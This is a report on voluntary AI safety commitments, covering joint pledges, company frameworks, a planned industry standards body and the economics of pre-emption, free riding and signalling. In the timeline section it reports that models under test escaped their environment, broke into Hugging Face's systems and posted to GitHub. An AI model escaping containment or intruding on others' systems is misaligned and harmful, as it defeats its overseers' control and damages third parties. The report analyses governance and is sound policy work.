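# Voluntary industry commitments on AI safety: when they work, and whether it matters if they come before or after an incident

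## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and how to judge them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about its conduct that no law required it to make. AI developers have made many since 2023, most of them about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and describes these promises as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

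A voluntary safety commitment works if the company acts differently because of it. Whether it matters if the commitment comes before or after an incident is a separate question. People often treat the two as one because they assume that a company that promises early means it and one that promises late is limiting the damage. But the timing of a promise can affect how sincere it looks without determining whether the company keeps it. A company may be admired for an early promise and then drop it as soon as a rival pulls ahead. A promise made after an incident can look like panic and still hold, because the incident also brought lawsuits and nervous customers.

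Governments that rely on companies' voluntary cooperation need to know whether it will last, and how sincere the companies sounded when they agreed to it is at best a clue. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, relies on the cooperation of the companies that build them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies cooperating voluntarily may still withhold a new model from the institute until its release, keep an incident to themselves, or do nothing when the institute disagrees with them about a model's safety.

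### Four forms of commitment

AI commitments come in four forms, which differ mainly in who writes the text and who can change it.

In a joint pledge brokered by a government, several companies sign one document. Six companies did so at the White House on 29 September 2026, when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has four points on internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms for the industry as "police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitment. No signatory can quietly rewrite a joint text, but a text that six competitors and a government all accept is likely to be general.

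A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. In February 2025, Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* listed frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Because only one company has to agree to a framework, the framework can be far more detailed than a joint pledge, but the company can also amend it whenever it likes.

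Technical standards set out a procedure or measurement that any organisation can adopt. The usual American reference for AI is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It is a loose example of a standard, closer to a guide than to a specification that a company can pass or fail.

An industry body with rules for its members adds an organisation that continues after the companies sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation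 for US brokerage firms. They have not said what enforcement powers it would have. This matters because FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the trade, and without comparable powers the new body would have a staff but no more ability to enforce its rules than a joint pledge has.

One form of voluntary commitment can lead to another. Signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments, a joint pledge, promised among other things to publish safety frameworks. The AI safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

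Membership also raises a free-rider problem, in which a company gains from the industry's good name without following the standard. The Authority would decide which models count as "frontier" and so need evaluation. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round. If the Authority increased public trust in AI generally, those companies would benefit too.

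Companies often make promises under regulatory threat, the perceived chance that government will impose rules if they do not act. These promises still count as voluntary, but some are borderline cases. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The same companies had endorsed outside audits in September as a form of self-policing, but a government deadline for hiring the auditors is hard to describe as either law or free choice.

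It is unclear whether companies promised anything in the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements on "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the confidential drafting talks, lists people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies as participants (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). LaCasse follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). According to Constantin's summary, the principles say that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly (*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). A company could endorse all of that without committing to any specific action or deadline, so an auditor would have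 little to check.

### A timeline, 2023 to 2026

In this report, an incident is a publicly known event in which a company's product or conduct caused serious harm or a serious breach of safety. The incident that divides the history of AI commitments took place in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later.

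- July 2023: the White House announces safety commitments by leading AI companies.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- February 2025: companies publish or update safety frameworks around the Paris summit.
- 14 July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a US-led standards body.
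- **16 July 2026, the dividing incident: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.**
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the Joint Commitment at the White House.
- 4 December 2026: the Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

### Believed, kept, effective

Perceived credibility is how strongly an audience believes that a company means its promise and will keep it. Warranted credibility is how likely the company is to keep the promise. Perceived credibility can be higher or lower than warranted credibility.

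Larkfield, an invented company, promises that an outside laboratory will test each of its frontier models for the ability to break into computer networks, and that it will release no model until the laboratory has reported. It makes this promise in a year without a major AI incident. Its founders have talked about safety for a decade, and four in five people who hear the promise expect the company to keep it. But little obliges Larkfield to do so, and none of its contracts depends on the promise. When a competitor launches a better model, Larkfield releases its own with the laboratory's testing half done.

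If Larkfield instead makes the same promise in the week after one of its models has broken into a hospital's network, newspapers treat it as damage control, and one person in five believes it. This time the company's insurer refuses to cover any model that lacks the laboratory's report, and Larkfield tests every model for the next three years. The doubters were wrong, but their doubt was reasonable because they could not see the insurance policy.

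Warranted credibility is a probability, so an observer cannot infer it from a single outcome. A company with a one-in-three chance of keeping its word will sometimes keep it. To estimate the chance, an observer needs either a run of similar promises or some knowledge of what the company would lose by a breach. Third-party verification, in which someone the company does not control checks its compliance, helps because it makes a breach easier to see. The laboratory would not count as a third party if Larkfield could dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

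A standard's effectiveness is how far it changes conduct or reduces harm, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose Larkfield releases ten models and has all ten tested, as it promised. If its customers would have insisted on tests for nine of them anyway, the promise added only one test. Now suppose Larkfield has only six tested, but would have tested two without the promise. It has broken its promise, yet the promise still added four tests. Counting kept promises can therefore overstate or understate their effect. Even the number of added tests is no guide to harm unless the tests catch what they are supposed to catch.

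Real promises can also end without being clearly kept or clearly broken. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military programme, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally withdrew the pledge in early 2025. Wildeford grants that the change may have had merit, and cites a 2021 contract with Israel as a sign that Google had begun to move away from the pledge earlier. The fairest way to score an open-ended promise is to count it as kept until the day it was withdrawn, at most. Anyone who relied on it to last longer is still let down, even if the company announced the change openly.

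### What "before" and "after" can mean

A company's adoption of a standard is pre-incident if it comes before an incident of the kind the standard is meant to prevent, and post-incident if it comes after one, whether at that company or at another in its industry. These definitions are harder to apply to actual companies than they look.

A company may make a commitment after its own incident or a rival's. When six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026, OpenAI was responding to something its own models had done about eleven weeks earlier, while Anthropic and Google were responding to a competitor's incident. Although they all adopted the same text on the same day, an observer might reasonably read OpenAI's signature as contrition and Google's as either prudence or an attempt to keep the damage to OpenAI's reputation from spreading to Google.

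Whether a commitment came before or after an incident also depends on what the phrase "of the kind" covers. Early in 2024 a political consultant used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Seoul commitments, made a few months later, came after an incident if the danger in question is deception of voters, but before one if it is an AI system breaking into another company's servers.

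Because incidents recur, a commitment can follow one and precede the next. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, it described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If a company had responded immediately with a new containment rule, the rule would have come after the GitHub incident but a day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion.

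The planned standards body is the hardest case to classify because it was proposed before the incident but the plan changed afterwards. 金融界 traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal of 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The intrusion itself had already happened by then, since Axios reports that the agent worked over a weekend, and the last weekend before the disclosure fell on 11 and 12 July. The proposal still counts as pre-incident because an incident is by definition publicly known. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* still said that industry and the administration might converge on a regulator like FINRA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' joint work in mid-September. By the end of that month,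 after a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, the companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight. If they do sign up to rules in 2027, most of the terms will have been drawn up after the incident, even though the idea came before it.

A company may also know more than the public does. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the intrusion. A promise that looks like foresight may be a response to a near miss that only insiders saw. For these reasons, calling a promise "early" or "late" is not very informative without naming the incident, the company where it happened, and the date the promise took its present form.

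### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can identify which incentives would lead a company to keep a promise, and what a reasonable audience should infer from the promise's timing, but not how strong those incentives are in the AI industry. Experiments on how people judge companies come closest to isolating the effect of timing, because researchers can tell different groups the same story and change only when the company acted. However, they measure perceived credibility, often that of a fictional company. To study conduct, one has to turn to statistical studies of other industries, which compare firms inside and outside a voluntary programme. A persistent problem with these studies is the selection effect, a difference between adopters and other firms that existed before adoption. If the cleaner firms join, the programme will look good whatever it does. Histories of single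 industries can show the order of events around a disaster, but a disaster changes the law, the insurance market and the public mood together, and there are few disasters to compare. Rost concedes a similar limit for a comparison of six cases, which can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes. Voluntary AI commitments combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutional design, and the comparison cannot show which of these accounts for their failings. Audits of AI pledges and successive versions of company frameworks provide direct evidence of whether AI companies did what they said, at least where the companies leave public traces, but they do not show what the same companies would have done without a pledge. The commitments made since July 2026 have had only a few months in which to fail. Opinion polls measure how far the public trusts AI companies to police themselves,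 which is not evidence of how the companies behave.

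## Why companies make and keep voluntary promises

Keeping a voluntary promise takes resources, if only engineers' time for tests, and no law requires it. Researchers have offered four main explanations of why companies make such promises anyway. A promise may keep regulation away, protect a reputation the company shares with its rivals, earn it a label that outsiders value, or satisfy the customers, insurers, investors and staff it depends on. Some of these motives give a company more reason than others to keep the promise after making it.

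### Forestalling regulation

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives the classic account of pre-emption. In its model, consumers must organise and lobby to get a law passed, which takes time and money. They will campaign only if the law would be worth more to them than that effort and expense. Companies can therefore avoid the law by improving just enough that the further gains from a law would not justify a campaign.

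Suppose a pollution law would be worth 50 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30. They would campaign and end up 20 better off. If companies first made voluntary cuts worth 21, the law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers would not campaign. They would end up 21 better off instead of 20, and the companies would have delivered less than half of what the law would have required. Both sides gain in this invented example, but people who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign lose out.

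Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. The measure is indirect, though, because people who join conservation groups may also be choosier about what they buy, and companies could have been responding to that.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

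An industry can fail to pre-empt regulation even when doing so would benefit it, because each company would rather the others paid. Suppose five firms can each adopt a safety standard at a cost of 20, and regulation would cost each firm 100. Without the standard, the probability of regulation is 0.5, so each firm expects to lose 50. If all five adopt the standard, the probability falls to 0.2 and each firm's expected loss from regulation falls to 20. Each firm spends 20 to reduce its expected loss by 30, so the group should adopt the standard.

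But suppose each of the five firms contributes only a fifth of that fall by joining. Joining then costs a firm 20 but lowers the probability by only 0.06, which saves it an expected 6. The firm is 14 better off staying out, whatever the other four do. If all five reason this way, nobody adopts the standard and each expects to lose 50, whereas universal adoption would have limited each firm's expected loss to 40, including the cost of joining. A firm will join only if staying out, or breaking the commitment later, would cost it more than 14 in other ways.

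Let *c* be the cost of the standard to each firm, *R* the cost of regulation to each firm, *d* the fall in the probability of regulation if everyone joins, and *n* the number of firms. The firms gain as a group if *dR* is greater than *c*, but a single firm acting alone gains only if *dR*/*n* is greater than *c*. When only the first condition holds, a firm has an incentive to join if the penalty for staying out exceeds *c* − *dR*/*n*.

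Delmas and Keller (2005), in a study of environmental programmes, point out that most voluntary programmes have no explicit penalty for free riders, yet some firms still join. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that a firm may supply a shared benefit by itself if its own share is large enough. If regulation would cost one of the five firms 400, joining would save it 24, so it would pay the 20 to join whatever the others did. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, finds this pattern in the American chemical and forestry industries, where the firms with the most to lose from a damaged reputation took the lead. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to found a standards body for frontier AI looks similar.

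Free riding also becomes less of a problem if the threat of regulation depends on whether the industry reaches a target. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets an environmental goal voluntarily. They find that some firms will join even though the others free ride. Suppose the probability of regulation drops to 0.2 only once three of the five firms adopt the standard. If one of the three left, it would save 20 and lose 30, so it stays. The other two firms get the same protection without adopting the standard. The industry as a whole still prefers this to no agreement, although Dawson and Segerson show that it is not the cheapest way to meet the goal.

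All of this depends on how likely regulation is. If its probability without a standard is only 0.25, universal adoption lowers it by 0.05, and each firm gains 5 for the 20 it spends. The standard then isn't worth adopting, even if the firms could bind one another to it. The same is true if a law is almost certain and the standard would only reduce its probability from 0.95 to 0.9. Pre-emption works when the threat is serious but companies can still reduce it substantially. A major incident can raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 in a few days. Companies then have a good reason to adopt a standard they had sensibly ignored, whether or not they feel remorse, and an equally good reason to drop it if the threat recedes.

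### A reputation held in common

Outsiders often judge the companies in an industry together. In 1996 the economist Jean Tirole argued that people judge each member of a group partly by the group's record because they see individual behaviour imperfectly. King, Lenox and Barnett extended the idea to whole industries in 2002 and called the result a "reputation commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that any one user can ruin. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, quotes an executive at the oil company Amoco who complained that the public held his firm guilty along with Exxon after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989.

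Barnett and King measured this effect in the US chemical industry, using share prices after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. In December 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Afterwards the loss was about 1.1 per cent, so a disaster can evidently give every company a larger stake in how its rivals behave. The loss became negligible once the industry had created Responsible Care, a code of conduct that its trade association required members to follow.

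A shared reputation does not ensure that each company will pay to protect it. An accident did less damage across the industry when the firm responsible belonged to Responsible Care, but members were no better shielded from other firms' accidents than non-members were. A company outside the programme therefore got much of the benefit without the cost, which is the free-rider problem again. Barnett and King also suggest that the programme worked by keeping the public better informed. If so, an industry can protect its shared reputation by explaining its accidents well, even if it has just as many of them.

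### Standards as clubs

One way to reduce free riding is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. Economists use the term "club good" for a benefit that many people can enjoy at once but that a provider can withhold from those who do not pay, such as a golf course or a toll road. James Buchanan founded the theory of such goods in 1965, and Potoski and Prakash apply it to voluntary standards. Here the club good is the label. Members earn it mainly by meeting the standard, and can use it to show customers, neighbours and regulators that they differ from companies that merely call themselves careful. In the five-firm example, a label worth 15 to each member would be enough, because joining would then bring a firm 21 at a cost of 20.

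The best-known club of this kind is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. By 2010 it covered 250,000 sites in 155 countries. Potoski and Prakash's earlier study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, put the initial cost of setting up and auditing the required system at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. They take the expense as a sign that joining commits some companies to environmental management they would not otherwise take on. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told them that a solid system took a lot of work to set up and audit, and that the certificate signalled a company's commitment.

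A stricter standard makes the label more impressive but discourages companies from joining, and few outsiders will recognise a label that hardly any company has. But if every company qualifies, the label doesn't distinguish any of them. The planned AI standards body will face this trade-off when it decides which models to cover and how hard its tests should be. If it wants every frontier developer to join, the most reluctant one will have a lot of influence over the terms.

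A member can also keep the label without doing the work it promised. Potoski and Prakash describe three "swords" against this: outside audits, publication of results, and penalties. They add that penalties are not always the right remedy. Some companies fail to comply because they lack the staff or knowledge, and training would help them more. Others may respond to peer disapproval, which the US nuclear industry has relied on heavily.

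The club's organisers may cheat too, by quietly weakening a standard after it has earned a good name. ISO makes this harder by requiring approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting a change and three-quarters of all members voting, and the American forestry industry's programme has an outside review board. An AI company's own safety framework usually has no such protection, so outsiders have less reason to treat the current version as a lasting commitment.

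### Pressure from customers, insurers, investors and staff

Customers and others can punish a company without help from the law. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding future liability and deterring boycotts among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, citing Baron (2001) on boycotts. Such pressure works best when the people applying it can see what a company does and target that company alone. For example, Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. A supplier that refused risked losing Ford's business, a loss its competitors would not share.

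Insurers can be just as precise in distinguishing between companies, but they don't have to be. Barnett and King quote a broker who said that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. An insurer that turns every company away gives none of them a reason to be careful. It has to offer better terms to companies that keep their promises if it is to reward them for doing so. Investors do distinguish between companies to some extent. In Barnett and King's data, an average accident lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4 per cent, more than it lowered other firms' share prices.

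Employees can force a company to make a promise, as Google's did over military AI, though that pledge did not last. They have the most power when they are hard to replace and agree with one another, and both conditions can change.

How much AI customers will pay for safety may depend on a company's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates for others. Frontier companies are in the developer's position, at least when they sell access to their models. Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers may well notice.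 Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against an attack on another company's servers.

### When a promise should hold

A company has reason to keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the breach. In the five-firm example, a firm gains 14 by breaking the promise while the others keep it. To deter that, the penalty must exceed 14 if every breach is discovered, 28 if half are, and 140 if one in ten is. A promise to publish test results before releasing a model is much easier to enforce than a promise to take safety seriously, because anyone can see whether the results were published.

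Other companies, as well as the state, can penalize a developer for breaking a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between AI developers using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread. In the model, punishing every developer that took risks could produce socially harmful results. When developers could instead choose whether to make a binding pledge, and only those who broke one were punished, the outcomes were socially beneficial in every scenario of a short race, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing. The result supports voluntary commitments that carry sanctions, but many real commitments carry none.

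Breaking a public promise sometimes carries a legal penalty. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) suggest that government could hold firms accountable if they claim to follow a standard but don't. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission already has broad powers against deceptive practices. A company can reduce this risk by wording its promise vaguely, or by publicly withdrawing it before acting differently.

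Someone also has to pay for inspections. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, observe that even voluntary agreements obviously need enforcement, but that earlier theorists had not addressed this rigorously. Each of the five firms is only 10 better off with the standard, so the standard is no longer worth having if inspections cost each firm more than 10.

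Voluntary agreements are easier to sustain in small groups. If the example had two firms instead of five, a firm would save 15 by joining, and a penalty of just over 5 would keep it in. With ten firms, it would save only 3 by joining, and the penalty would have to exceed 17. One rival is also easier to watch than nine. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which ought to help, but the group that matters includes every company whose models could cause the harm in question, and some of those companies may be outside the agreement.

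The outside threat also has to last. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. He adds that they need clear and impartial checks on compliance, and often a forum for changing the rules. A successful standard can weaken the pressure behind it. If legislators shelve a bill because the industry seems to be in order, and campaigners turn to other causes, regulation may become so unlikely that companies no longer benefit from following the standard. Companies would therefore probably keep a promise made after an incident fairly well at first, and less well as the incident recedes, unless a contract or an outside body has replaced the original threat.

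### What a race does to the incentives

Competition for market share raises the gain from breaking a promise. Suppose one of the five firms could launch a product ahead of its rivals and earn an extra 50 by skipping some of its safety tests. Its gain from breaking the promise would rise from 14 to 64, and a penalty of 20, which would have been enough to deter it before, would no longer be enough. The tests cost the same as before, but the firm now gives up a market lead by waiting for them.

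Rivals can retaliate by abandoning their own restraint. If the five firms face the same choice every year, and the standard collapses for good once one of them breaks it, the firm that breaks it gains 14 in the first year and loses 10 every year after. A firm will therefore keep its promise if it values money a year from now at least about 58 per cent as much as money today. With the extra 50 at stake, the figure rises to about 86 per cent. A company that is short of cash, or that believes the race will be over in two years, may value future money less than that.

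*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes up this problem in response to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The threat that both will race in future can persuade each to go slower now, without government involvement. But under certain conditions on risk, and on how heavily the firms discount the future, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to race for ever. Subgame-perfect means that each firm's plan remains its best response to the other's at every stage, so neither can rely on an empty threat. Two companies may therefore both prefer a slower pace and still be unable to keep to one.

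Tsoy's result shows that competition does not always work against safety. When buyers can judge safety and are willing to pay for it, firms that cut corners may lose customers. Competition is most dangerous when buyers reward speed and the harm would fall on somebody else.

### Private standards or law

Mueller and Yoo make the fullest case for governing AI mainly through private standards. They mean specific, checkable procedures agreed in bodies open to industry, academics and civil society, not the general ethical principles many companies have endorsed. One advantage is flexibility. Rival standards can compete, and one that few people expected may win, whereas if a regulator picks a method too early, everyone may be stuck with it. Many observers once thought Bluetooth would connect devices to local networks, for example, but Wi-Fi proved faster and had a longer range.

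Mueller and Yoo argue that the people who build AI systems understand them best, and that governments struggle to hire such people when new PhDs can earn up to $800,000 in industry. Private bodies can also revise their rules more quickly. Officials drafted the EU's AI Act assuming that each system would have a particular use, and legislators had to overhaul the text after ChatGPT appeared. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws do. Mueller and Yoo don't call private rule-making ideal, but they argue that it should be compared with government regulation as it actually works, including its delays and its own susceptibility to lobbying.

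Companies have less commercial reason to follow AI safety standards than Wi-Fi standards. A device that ignores a common wireless standard won't connect to other manufacturers' devices, whereas an AI product still works if its developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those against algorithmic bias, impose costs with no immediate return, and that sceptics will expect more "ethics washing". They also recognise that companies might favour whichever standards body writes the most lenient rules, or dominate the drafting because they can afford full-time specialists. In one of their examples, civil society groups make up 15 per cent of a body's participants, and the body can declare a consensus even though most of those groups object. Mueller and Yoo would prevent this by requiring agreement within each stakeholder group.

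Defenders of voluntary standards answer the charge that they are weak mainly by arguing that weak standards invite regulation, which gives companies a reason to adopt stronger ones. They also point out that a company choosing a visibly laxer standard risks a public backlash, and that existing negligence, product liability and discrimination law applies to AI anyway. A court may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care.

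The first of these replies is hard to reconcile with another part of Mueller and Yoo's case. They recommend private standards partly because American politics has become hostile to regulatory agencies, but the same hostility makes the threat of regulation less believable. They urge governments to keep the threat credible, which may be difficult for a government that has just lost interest in regulating. The argument from existing law is stronger, because a lawsuit does not depend on whether legislators want to regulate. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and Mueller and Yoo accept that the courts are adapting to AI slowly.

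The most serious objection is that private standards may take the place of better laws. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that reach environmental goals. It shows that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax, rather than the low-cost way to avoid inefficient regulation that earlier work had described. A scheme displaces nothing if the tax could not have passed anyway, but it does damage if it makes a feasible tax look unnecessary. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) warns that activists who put all their energy into voluntary campaigns may weaken government's long-term capacity to restrain companies, and concludes that private efforts may work best as a supplement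 to public enforcement. There is also some experimental evidence that private rules reduce support for law.

Potoski and Prakash accept that some programmes exist mainly to head off regulation, but they think results matter more than the founders' motives, because a programme that began as a political manoeuvre can become more serious over time. The wish to avoid regulation also doesn't explain why campaigning groups that distrust companies have set up their own voluntary standards in forestry and fishing.

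When a voluntary standard makes a law less likely, the public's loss depends on how much harm the law would have prevented. In the five-firm example, the standard reduces the probability of regulation from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose that all the firms comply with the standard and that a law, if passed, would replace it. The public is then better off with the standard unless the law would prevent more than about 2.7 times as much harm as the standard does. If the firms comply only half the time, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times the harm that full compliance would prevent.

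## What the date of a promise can reveal

Outsiders know when a company made a promise but seldom know what it would lose by breaking it, so many read the date as a clue to how much the company cares about safety. Economists call such a clue a signal, and it is informative only if companies that care less would have been less likely to send it. An incident can make the signal less informative by giving every company in the industry a reason to promise something.

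### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asks how an employer can recognise productive applicants before hiring them. In his main example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, but it costs the less productive workers twice as much, in money or effort. Suppose a degree costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75, and the employer pays 2 to workers with a degree and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have only 0.5 left after getting the degree, and does better to take the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, and so gets the degree. The employer can therefore rely on degrees to identify the more productive workers.

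The degree sorts the workers because it costs the two groups different amounts. Spence points out that if it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An AI safety standard can sort developers only under the same condition. Outside testing of every model costs less for a developer that already tests carefully than for one that would have to delay its products. But a rich company that cares little about safety can also afford the testing more easily than a start-up can, so an expensive standard may partly sort companies by wealth.

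Some promises cost nothing to make, and economists call these cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender with private information and a receiver whose response affects them both. The sender gives only a rough report of the truth, and the report can be more informative when the two sides want similar things. If a company gains from looking careful whether or not it is, it will describe itself as careful either way. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on corporate environmental ratings, counts endorsing a voluntary framework as cheap talk and refitting a factory as a costly signal. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that AI developers' statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also reliably behave better.

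A company can make a promise for free and still be penalised for breaking it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, distinguishes "sunk costs", which the sender bears whatever happens, from "tying hands", where the sender is penalised only for going back on its word. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this distinction to AI, treating large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs and public commitments to test models as tying hands. A testing laboratory costs money in any year, but a public commitment ties a company's hands only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. In a quiet year few people may be watching, so the commitment barely constrains the company. The same commitment constrains it more after an incident, when more people are likely to be watching.

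### An illustration with 1,000 firms

The figures here are invented. Of 1,000 firms, 500 are serious about safety and 500 are not, and an observer cannot tell them apart. The table compares three situations in which the firms might be asked to adopt a standard.

| Situation | Serious firms adopting | Other firms adopting | Chance that an adopter is serious | Chance that a refuser is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
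| Costly standard, before an incident | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Costly standard, after an incident | 95% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Free pledge, before an incident | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the incident, 300 serious firms and 50 others adopt the costly standard, so 300 of the 350 adopters are serious. Afterwards, 475 serious firms and 400 others adopt it, so an adopter is only slightly more likely to be serious than a firm picked at random. The standard costs the same, but it is now worth paying for even if a firm doesn't care about safety, because adopting it may calm customers and legislators. Spence foresaw the same possibility for education, which may stop working as a signal if its return is so high relative to its cost that everyone invests in it.

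Bénabou and Tirole similarly conclude in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that rewards and punishments make it harder to tell whether someone did a good deed out of goodwill. Publicity can have the same effect if some people care more than others about how others see them.

A promise's early date is informative only if the company gave something up. Anthropic gave up time it could not recover when it delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. Signing a statement of principles in the same period would have been much less informative.

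Refusal is more revealing after an incident than before. Before an incident, 200 serious firms and 450 others refuse, so almost a third of the refusers are serious. Afterwards, only 25 serious firms and 100 others refuse, so the share falls to a fifth. In *Laws and Norms* (2024), Bénabou and Tirole describe this in terms of honour and stigma. As more people do the right thing, those who do it earn less honour and those who don't incur more stigma. After an incident, an observer may therefore learn more from which companies are missing from a joint pledge than from which ones signed it. The inference is weaker if the missing companies have a good excuse, such as a standard that does not fit their products.

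The table treats "before" and "after" as separate cases, as if firms in the "after" case had no chance to adopt the standard before the incident. If the same firms had both chances and the early adopters stayed in, the newcomers after the incident would be 175 serious firms and 350 others. Only one newcomer in three would be serious, which is worse than the even odds the observer started with. Joining late therefore looks bad if the firm could have joined early, though still better than never joining. Once an incident has happened, having adopted the standard beforehand is what Spence calls an "index", an attribute that its owner cannot change.

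### How often firms keep early and late promises

These figures concern sincerity, but an observer may care more about whether firms keep their promises. Suppose serious firms keep 90 per cent of their promises and other firms keep 20 per cent, but scrutiny after an incident raises the other firms' rate to 60 per cent. Firms would then keep about 80 per cent of costly early promises and about 76 per cent of late ones. Late promises would be nearly as reliable, even though they are a much weaker signal of sincerity. If scrutiny fades and the other firms return to 20 per cent, the rate for late promises drops to 58 per cent, only slightly above the 55 per cent for free early promises.

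More firms also make promises after the incident. Of the original 1,000 firms, 280 make and keep the costly promise before the incident, and about 670 do so after it. About 510 still keep it once scrutiny has faded. A government that wants as many developers as possible to run a test might therefore prefer the late promise, although some serious firms would have run the test without promising anything.

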